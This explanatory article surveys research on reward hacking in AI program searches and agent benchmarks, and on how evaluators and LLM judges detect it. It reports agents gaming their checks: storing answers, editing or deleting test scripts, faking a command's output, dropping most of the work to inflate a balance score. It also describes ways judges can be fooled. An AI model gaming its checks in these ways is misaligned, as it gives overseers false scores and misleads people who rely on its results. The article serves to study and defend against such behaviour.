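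Testing the evaluator on one kind of honest solution isn't enough, either. In round 11, a fixer repaired the fault after happening to test a solution that used the blocked function. The evaluator then accepted 94% of Gemini's solutions but only 22% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to call NVIDIA's matrix library in a way that another defence broke. Two rounds later, fixes imported from the pool had undone the repair, and the evaluator again rejected every solution.

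The 0% result also has limits. The researchers tested the evaluator on only one task, multiplying square matrices, because all the KernelBench tasks share the same checks. They counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12x, so a false speed-up of 5x would have counted as a failure. With no successes in 49 unguided attacks, the true success rate could still be about 6%.

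They also used every version of the evaluator to score the same saved attacks. They consider this fair because their attackers saw neither the evaluator nor its verdicts. In a program search, however, the language model receives the score of each earlier program and can build on any attack that the evaluator accepted.

### Fewer attacks and fewer legitimate solutions

Terminal-Bench is a harder test of the loop because each task has its own checks. Zhong and colleagues used 77 tasks, this time with Gemini 3 Flash as a real solver. Unguided attacks by the stronger model succeeded 39% of the time before hardening and 17% afterwards. The success rate of eight known human-devised attacks fell only from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

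If 10 of every 100 attempts were unguided attacks and the rest were honest, the original evaluators would pass about 68 honest attempts and 4 attacks, and the hardened ones about 59 and 2. Hardening would halve the false passes but also lose nine or ten honest ones. That may not be worthwhile for a benchmark that ranks honest agents. It makes more sense for a search that keeps only its top few programs, because a single false score can displace all the real ones.

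The evaluators still became too strict because the solver has to pass only once after each change, so a change can accept one legitimate solution and reject others. In a task about repairing a statistical program, the fixer added a check that compared intermediate results with a reference. The check blocked programs that faked success, but it also rejected programs that had legitimately changed the formula. An author can reduce this risk by keeping every legitimate solution found so far and rerunning them all after each change, which costs less than asking a model for new ones.

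### Attacks the loop does not find

The loop can repair only the weaknesses that its hacker discovers. The most effective of the eight known attacks on Terminal-Bench still worked in 73% of attempts after hardening, down from 87%. Zhong and colleagues say that some attacks devised by people take creative steps that their agents miss.

Repairs can even make an evaluator easier to attack. When the hacker couldn't read the evaluator's code but the fixers still shared their repairs, the success rate of known attacks rose from 43% to 51%, excluding runs that solved the task honestly. The repairs added code around the tests but didn't protect the parts that these attacks used.

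Other weaknesses come from the design, and changing the checks can't fix them. Wang and colleagues had BenchJack attack benchmarks again after a coding agent repaired them. On four benchmarks that kept the agent well separated from the evaluator, three rounds of attack and repair cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. On benchmarks where the agent and evaluator shared an environment, the repairs blocked the original attack, but BenchJack soon found another. For some tasks, no check of the final state can show whether the agent did the work.

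Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on model fees for all their hardening and testing, and the KernelBench experiments also used eight data-centre GPUs for about two days. Someone building one small evaluator can do much of this by hand, asking a language model to cheat and then fixing the flaws it finds.

### Four ways to review a high scorer

EVILGENIE, the benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, uses 154 hard problems from programming contests to compare four ways of catching programs that cheat despite these precautions. An agent works in a folder that contains the problem, a blank solution file, some tests and the script that runs them, and it can edit all four. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They tested the commercial coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Gemini CLI (Google).

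**Held-out tests.** Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three were rough methods that worked only on some inputs, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other rough methods, all from Claude Code, passed the held-out tests too because the contest's own tests were too narrow.

A check for edited files caught Gemini CLI deleting the test script in a handful of runs and modifying it in another. The deletions were probably routine cleanup. The submitted solution was correct in every case, so the check revealed unwanted behaviour but no false scores.

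A language model that reads the code is usually called a judge. Gabor and colleagues gave several judges the problem and final program for each of 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were hacks. The judges classed each program as a hack, a rough method or an honest attempt. GPT-5 missed two hacks and wrongly flagged three honest programs. On the problems with sound tests, it missed none and wrongly flagged one.

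Human review was the standard for judging the other three methods. The researchers read 27 submissions, mostly those that another method had flagged, and spot-checked some of the rest. A hack that no method flagged would therefore probably have counted as honest, so the judges' true miss rates may be higher than reported.

Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to a good judge for detecting cheating. The tests are still useful for scoring, because a program with stored answers loses points on new inputs even if nobody identifies it as cheating. No such program passed all the held-out tests on a problem with sound tests. The score should therefore include results on held-out inputs, and a judge can look for what they miss.

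The judge's good results may also depend on short programs and clear problems. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 longer records of coding work, averaging 26 messages each. The best judge scored 45% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and 63% when it could compare several records at once, so it may help to show a judge a suspicious program next to ordinary ones.

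A newer comparison, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges, the best of which was right more than 93% of the time. But the four strongest judges with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long records of agents using tools than on other material.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is given to read. Bercovich and colleagues set a judge's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 44% when it was given just the commands and their results. In a program search, the judge may have only the code.

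### Judges in a search and in a benchmark

A judge can work during the search or after it. In Vesper, the search system by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second agent reads each program after the evaluator has scored it. If this agent flags a suspected hack, the system bars the program from becoming a parent.

This reviewer flagged about 8% of the stronger model's programs in one setting and 17% in another, but none of the weaker model's. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need more checking. They do not report how many of the flagged programs a person would also call hacks.

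The review also used part of the search's budget. With the same total amount of text to read and write, the stronger model produced 338 programs with review and 452 without. The weaker model's best score was 2.62721 with review and 2.63586 without, but two runs per setting are too few to show that the review caused the difference.

Ordinary code could have done most of this review for circle packing by applying the area limit and checking the geometry completely. A reviewing agent is more useful when the task asks for a method and the evaluator can test it on only some inputs.

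Software optimisation is a task of that kind. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, collected 102 tasks from 10 software projects in which an agent has to make existing code faster. To succeed, it must keep the code correct and achieve at least 95% of the speed-up that an expert programmer got. The benchmark's HackDetector, which Shetty and Jain describe, then reviews the changes that pass:

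1. It assembles a file with the tests, the expert's change, the agent's change and a written list of what counts as improvement or gaming.
2. It asks GPT-5 several times, independently, whether the change is a hack.
3. It takes the majority verdict and reports the share of votes for it as its confidence.

Shetty and Jain refined the list by checking hundreds of the detected hacks by hand. When they also applied the detector to attempts that failed the tests, it classed an average of 30% of all attempts as hacks, including the 18% that had passed the correctness tests.

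One of these hacks shows why reading the code can help. A program had to check whether a list of positions was an unbroken run, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The agent's version looked only at the first, middle and last entries, so it would accept 0, 1, 2, 7, 4. Random lists would rarely expose the fault because they almost never have the right three entries, but a reader can see at once that the program skips most of the list.

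### The judge as an imperfect scorer

A judge's opinion can be wrong in ways that a recomputed score can't. A program could even contain text addressed to the judge, a weakness that Wang and colleagues list among common flaws. A search that rewards programs the judge approves will also tend to keep programs that fool the judge. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works once a model trains against it.

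Asking a model for its verdict several times and taking the majority helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If each verdict were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But a model that misunderstands a program will probably misunderstand it all five times. Two different models can also make the same mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning tasks with tempting shortcuts, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labeled a deliberately difficult set of runs. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, but the human labels matched their verdict on only 18 of those 23.

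These weaknesses are a good reason not to let a judge set or raise a score, but a weaker reason not to use one at all. If the evaluator computes the score and the judge can only hold a program back, a mistaken judge can miss a hack or delay a legitimate program, but it can't create a false score.

A judge can also help improve the tests. Zhang and colleagues had two judges read 453 fast kernels that had passed their hidden tests. One kernel averaged about a billion values but matched them up wrongly. With random inputs, the average was still almost correct, so the tests missed the error. When the researchers removed the details of the test inputs from the prompt, the models wrote correct kernels for this task and for the three others with confirmed hacks.

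### False alarms when cheating is rare

If very few programs cheat, most of the programs that even an accurate judge accuses will be honest. Suppose a search produces 10,000 programs and 100 of them cheat. Gabor and colleagues quote error rates that METR measured for GPT-5 as a judge, which missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly accused 4.6% of honest runs. At these rates, the judge would catch 83 of the 100 cheating programs and wrongly accuse 455 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 83 of the 538 accusations, or 15%, would be right.

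In EVILGENIE, the same model also missed 16.7% of hacks but wrongly flagged only about 1% of legitimate programs. The table shows what share of flagged programs would be hacks at each false alarm rate.

| Programs that cheat | 1% false alarms | 4.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 2% |

The miss rate in EVILGENIE is very uncertain because it comes from two misses among 12 hacks. The true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. This uncertainty has little effect on the table when cheating is common, but it matters a lot to a user who wants to know how many hacks remain.

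One judge flagged 40 of the 453 kernels that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, and the other flagged 14. They agreed on six, and a manual review found that four were real hacks and two were legitimate. Requiring agreement removed most of the false alarms, but it may also have hidden real faults. The second judge alone flagged eight kernels, which the researchers describe as wrong simplifications whose results happened to fall within the tolerance.

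How much a false alarm matters depends on what is done with the flagged program. A search can bar 455 honest programs from becoming parents and still have more than 9,400 left. The loss is greater if the judge tends to suspect unusual programs, since a real discovery may look unusual. Both of the legitimate kernels that the two judges flagged used a standard way of tuning code to a fixed size. A person should therefore read the program before anyone deletes a record or accuses a model of cheating.

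Reviewing only the highest scorers makes the judge's flags more reliable, if cheating raises the score. Suppose 25 of the 100 cheating programs are among the top 50. With METR's error rates, the judge would flag about 21 of those 25 and one program that doesn't cheat, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. It would miss about four cheating programs, but 50 programs are few enough for a person to read them all.

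## What a correctly recomputed score does not show

A score can mislead the people who rely on it even when an evaluator computes it correctly from output the candidate really produced. The formula may leave out part of the task, or the tests may differ too much from real use. A real gain may have a different cause from the one people credit. Some tasks leave no evidence for an evaluator to check.

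### A load balancer that ignored most of the experts

Some large language models contain many parts called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. The operator spreads the experts over many GPUs. Some experts get far more text than others, so the operator duplicates the heavily used ones and places the copies so that no GPU slows down the others.

In one task in *Let the Barbarians In*, the candidate program chose how many copies to make and where to put them. The evaluator calculated a balance factor by dividing the average load per GPU by the load on the busiest GPU, which gives 1 if all the loads are equal. The score was the average of this factor and a term that rewarded a short running time.

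One program achieved a high balance factor by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The formula allowed this because it measured how evenly the GPUs shared the work, but not whether they did all of it.

In an invented example, four experts receive 60, 20, 10 and 10 pieces of text, and there are two GPUs. If no expert is copied, the best placement puts the expert with 60 pieces on one GPU and the other three on the other. The loads are then 60 and 40, with an average of 50, so the balance factor is 50/60, or about 0.83. A program that places only the two experts with 10 pieces each, one on each GPU, gets a perfect balance factor of 1 but leaves 80 of the 100 pieces unprocessed.

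The researchers repaired their evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert. A more general check would require the GPUs to process as many pieces of text as arrived. This would catch any program that drops work, even in a way the researchers hadn't thought of.

*Let the Barbarians In* lists load balancing among the tasks whose results are easy to check, because an evaluator can confirm that the program schedules everything. This evaluator did not check this. One way to find such gaps is to use the formula to calculate the score of a program that does as little as possible. Ratios and averages need particular care, because a program can often improve them by leaving out difficult cases.

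Even a large set of tests can leave out part of a task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a C compiler, written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision, that passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. The suite checks only that valid programs produce the right output, but a compiler must also reject invalid ones. This compiler accepted, for example, a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. It scored 83.3% on a new set of 299 tests, and most of its failures were among the 61 tests that contained invalid programs.

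### Penalties that are worth paying

Once the evaluator's author has found a missing constraint, the evaluator can either reject outputs that break it or subtract points from their scores, which is called a soft penalty. Google Cloud warns in its guide that, with a soft penalty, AlphaEvolve may get a higher total score by ignoring the constraint than by obeying it.

Suppose there are 100 experts, and the evaluator gives balance a score out of 100, then subtracts a fixed number of points for each expert without a copy. The table compares three invented programs under three penalties.

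| Program | Balance | Score at 0.1 points per expert | Score at 1 point | Score at 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every expert | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Leaves out one busy expert | 72 | 71.9 | 71 | 32 |
| Leaves out 97 experts | 99 | 89.3 | 2 | −3,781 |

Google Cloud advises increasing the penalty substantially. In this example, raising it from 0.1 to 1 point makes the extreme program score lower than the valid one, but a program that leaves out one busy expert still scores higher. Since balance can't exceed 100, a penalty above 34 points makes any program with a violation score lower than the valid program.

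That calculation works only because a program can't leave out a fraction of an expert. If violations can be arbitrarily small, like the overlap between two circles, there may be no fixed penalty that stops all of them from raising the score. Scoring every invalid output below every valid one, as in the circle-packing example, avoids this problem. It also fits the advice in *Let the Barbarians In* to penalise invalid programs instead of giving them all zero, so that the search can reuse their good parts.

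If programs keep violating the constraint, Google Cloud suggests stating in the problem description that violations make a solution invalid regardless of its score. The language model may then write fewer such programs, but the search will still favor any that score well.

Weights also matter when both goals are legitimate. In the load-balancing task, the researchers say they struggled to decide how much balance should count against running time. Their best program chose a placement of experts in 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for a company's unpublished program, and achieved similar balance. If a service chose a new placement once a minute, the faster program would save about 0.03% of its time. Raising the balance factor from 0.66 to 0.70 could increase the service's output by about 6%, because the busiest GPU holds up the others. The right weights therefore depend on how often the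 service chooses a new placement, which the formula doesn't include.

### Faster kernels that did not speed up training

A program can also improve on every test and be no better in real use. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang of Weco AI, measured how often this happened. Coding agents worked on 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench and ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of contest problems on topics such as scheduling and packing. The agents had 100 steps to improve a visible score, and the researchers also computed a score that the agents couldn't see.

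| Task | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Speed of the kernel on its own | Speed of training a whole model that uses the kernel |
| Contest problems | Results on a limited set of test cases | Results on the full set |

The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if its visible score improved but its hidden score did not. By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the contest results were reward hacking.

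Those figures combine five versions of the agent. With the basic version, the rate for the three language models ranged from 70.5% to 84.0% on kernels and from 33.3% to 55.7% on contest problems. On kernels, more searching widened the gap between the visible and hidden success rates from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The study's definition of reward hacking is broad, though. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of a model's training time and an agent makes it twice as fast. Total training time falls by only 1%. Timing noise could easily hide that gain, and the study would then count a sound kernel as reward hacking. Other kernels are useless for training. Zhao and colleagues mention edits that disable the gradients a model needs to learn. The study's rates therefore measure how often visible gains failed to carry over, not how often agents cheated.

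The researchers also had agents review their own searches for signs of reward hacking. On kernels, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5% when the agent had a 15% chance of reviewing its work after each step, but it didn't fall at 10% or 20%. It is hard to see why only the middle setting would help, so the improvement may not be repeatable. Having the agent review every new best result lowered the rate to 59.1% on kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on contest problems.

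*SpecBench* applies the same idea to 30 larger programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the task description already requires. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but it couldn't group rows by a column that came from a join.

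Search can favour the worse program in such cases. In one run, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later chose a program that only looked up stored outputs, because it passed 97% of the visible tests, even though it passed none of the hidden ones.

Adding visible tests that combine features doesn't reliably reduce the difference between the visible and hidden scores. It reduced the difference from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database, but increased it by 25 points for a C compiler. The difference can also be misleading without the hidden score, since a compiler that fails every test has a difference of zero.

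Realistic tests are often too slow to run on every candidate. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends testing in stages, starting with a quick estimate and ending with a test on the real system. An evaluator for kernels could time each kernel in isolation, then run the fastest 20 in a real training program and rank them by the result.

Selecting agents on hidden scores may also make them less likely to reward hack. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a search that rewrote a research agent's code and kept new versions according to scores the agent couldn't see. None of the selection tasks involved kernels, but on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train, reward hacking fell from 21 cases (55%) with the first agent to 12 (32%) with the last. An agent that people had developed over two years reward hacked in 15 cases (39%), which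 is too close to 12 to show which of the two agents does so less often.

### Where the gains in a program search come from

The cause of a gain matters when people cite a score as evidence that AI systems invent algorithms, or that one search system is better than another. Pelleriti and colleagues distinguish four possible causes: a new algorithm, better settings for an existing one, a new combination of ideas the language model had already learned, and overfitting to the evaluator.

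EvoTrace, built to study these causes, is a collection of 121 runs by four search systems on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. It contains 10,672 programs and the prompts that produced them, so other researchers can repeat individual steps.

A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and many edits belonged to more than one. The most common type changed numerical settings, such as the number of times a program restarts its search, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm as for other edits, and 1.61 times as high for edits that made the code more efficient.

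The largest figure, 3.58, was for edits that added or removed an outside library. It is also the least reliable, because it comes from only 104 edits. When a researcher labelled 200 edits by hand to check the language model's labels, they were unreliable only for this type.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the gain could come from better settings alone. They took programs from the middle of runs, kept each program's structure fixed, and used a standard tuning method to try 24 combinations of settings. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one run, the search reached 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave a score of 0.886.

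This result suggests that ordinary tuning could have replaced much of the later work on the mathematical tasks, so a fair comparison of two search systems should tune the programs from both. It doesn't mean that the search contributed nothing, because the search had already shaped the programs that the researchers tuned.

The runs also repeated a lot of work. About 30% of added lines matched lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had deleted. According to the paper's appendix, this figure includes changes to comments and lines that differ only in their numbers, so the share of exact repeats may be lower. The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some increase is expected because deleted lines accumulate over a run.

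For 36 steps that had set a new best score, the researchers gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically achieved 76% of the original score. The researchers conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible, but their evidence is weaker than it seems. When a new best program beats its parent by only a few per cent, as it often does, a program with 76% of its score is worse than the parent.

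None of these tests can show whether an idea was new to the language model. In *Let the Barbarians In*, a search that started from a random ordering of database transactions found the best published method. The researchers think the model had probably seen that method in its training data. For the load-balancing task, one program used Hamilton's method, an old rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states. In an experiment with different prompts, the search found this method after the researchers suggested proportional allocation, so they deserve some of the credit.

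### Tasks that leave no evidence

Most evaluators examine what a candidate has produced by the end of its run, so they cannot distinguish the right method from a wrong one if both produce the same final state. Zhong and colleagues give an example from Terminal-Bench in which the agent has to destroy a file by overwriting its contents several times. Ordinary deletion removes the file from its folder, but the contents may stay on the disk until something else overwrites them. The two results look identical inside the agent's container because the container has no access to the underlying disk.

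To solve this problem, the evaluator's author has to change what the evaluator can observe, because no change to the checking code would be enough. For instance, the evaluator could give the agent a virtual disk and inspect the disk's raw contents after the run. This would distinguish overwriting from deletion, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had overwritten the file once or three times. To count the overwrites, the evaluator would have to record every write to the disk from outside the container.

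A record of the agent's commands is weaker evidence, because the agent may have replaced the program that a command runs. In another task that Zhong and colleagues examined, the agent had to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. One solution replaced the program that lists the available resolutions with a script that printed the three expected ones. The evaluator relied on this list, so it accepted a reported score.

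An evaluator may also be unable to check rules about what an agent must not do. An agent that sends a confidential file to another computer may leave its own folder in the same state as an agent that follows the rules. The evaluator can't detect the copy by inspecting the folder, though it can block or record network traffic. If the evaluator can't get the evidence it needs, the task's author should change the task or remove it.

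### When the party running the evaluation cheats

When a company tests its own AI system, it controls the computer, the evaluator and the published score. Zhong and colleagues call it developer-assisted cheating when a developer deliberately gives an agent answers or other privileged information. They distinguish this from reward hacking because no fix to the evaluator's code can stop someone who controls the software around it.

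A developer can also publish a misleading score without changing the evaluator or leaking an answer. For example, it could run a noisy evaluation ten times and publish only the highest score, which the evaluator computed correctly. A digital signature on the results wouldn't reveal this, because it proves who signed them but not how many other runs there were.

An independent rerun can expose both kinds of cheating. This is easy if the result is an object such as a packing, because anyone can download it and recompute its score. For an agent, another party has to run the evaluation on its own computers and choose the inputs after the developer hands over the agent. If the language model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can still see the new inputs as they arrive and could give the model extra help. The rerun is more convincing if the other party also has a copy of the model.

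### Keeping the claim as narrow as the check

One reply to these problems is that a narrow score is still useful if nobody claims more than the evaluator checked. How well this reply addresses them depends on what the evaluator didn't check.

Recomputing the score works well for most of the EvoTrace results, because the score of a mathematical object is equally valid whether the search invented an algorithm or only tuned one. The researchers can publish the object and its score without saying that the system discovered a new method.

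For kernels, the reply is only partly convincing. A kernel may run twice as fast on its own, which is a good reason to try it in a real program. But if about three quarters of such gains don't carry over to training, most people who try these kernels for training will be disappointed. The developer could save them the trouble by testing the best kernels in a few real models first.

It would be accurate to say that the load balancer balanced the work it hadn't dropped, but this narrow claim would be useless because no operator wants a model that has lost 97% of its experts. However carefully the claim is worded, a search still wastes computing time improving such programs, so the evaluator needs the missing constraint.

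A narrow claim about the deleted file could be dangerous. The evaluator can truthfully report that the file is no longer visible inside the container, but someone who has to destroy medical records needs to know whether anyone can recover them, and the evaluator hasn't checked that. If the party running the evaluation is dishonest, narrowing the claim doesn't help at all, because even the narrow claim may be false.

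Shortening a claim can also widen it by accident. *Let the Barbarians In* summarises its load-balancing result as "13× faster load balancing". The figure refers only to the time the program takes to choose a placement, but readers could think the GPUs finish their work 13 times sooner. A more precise summary would be that, in a simulation, the program chose placements in 1.51 milliseconds instead of 19.5, with similar balance.
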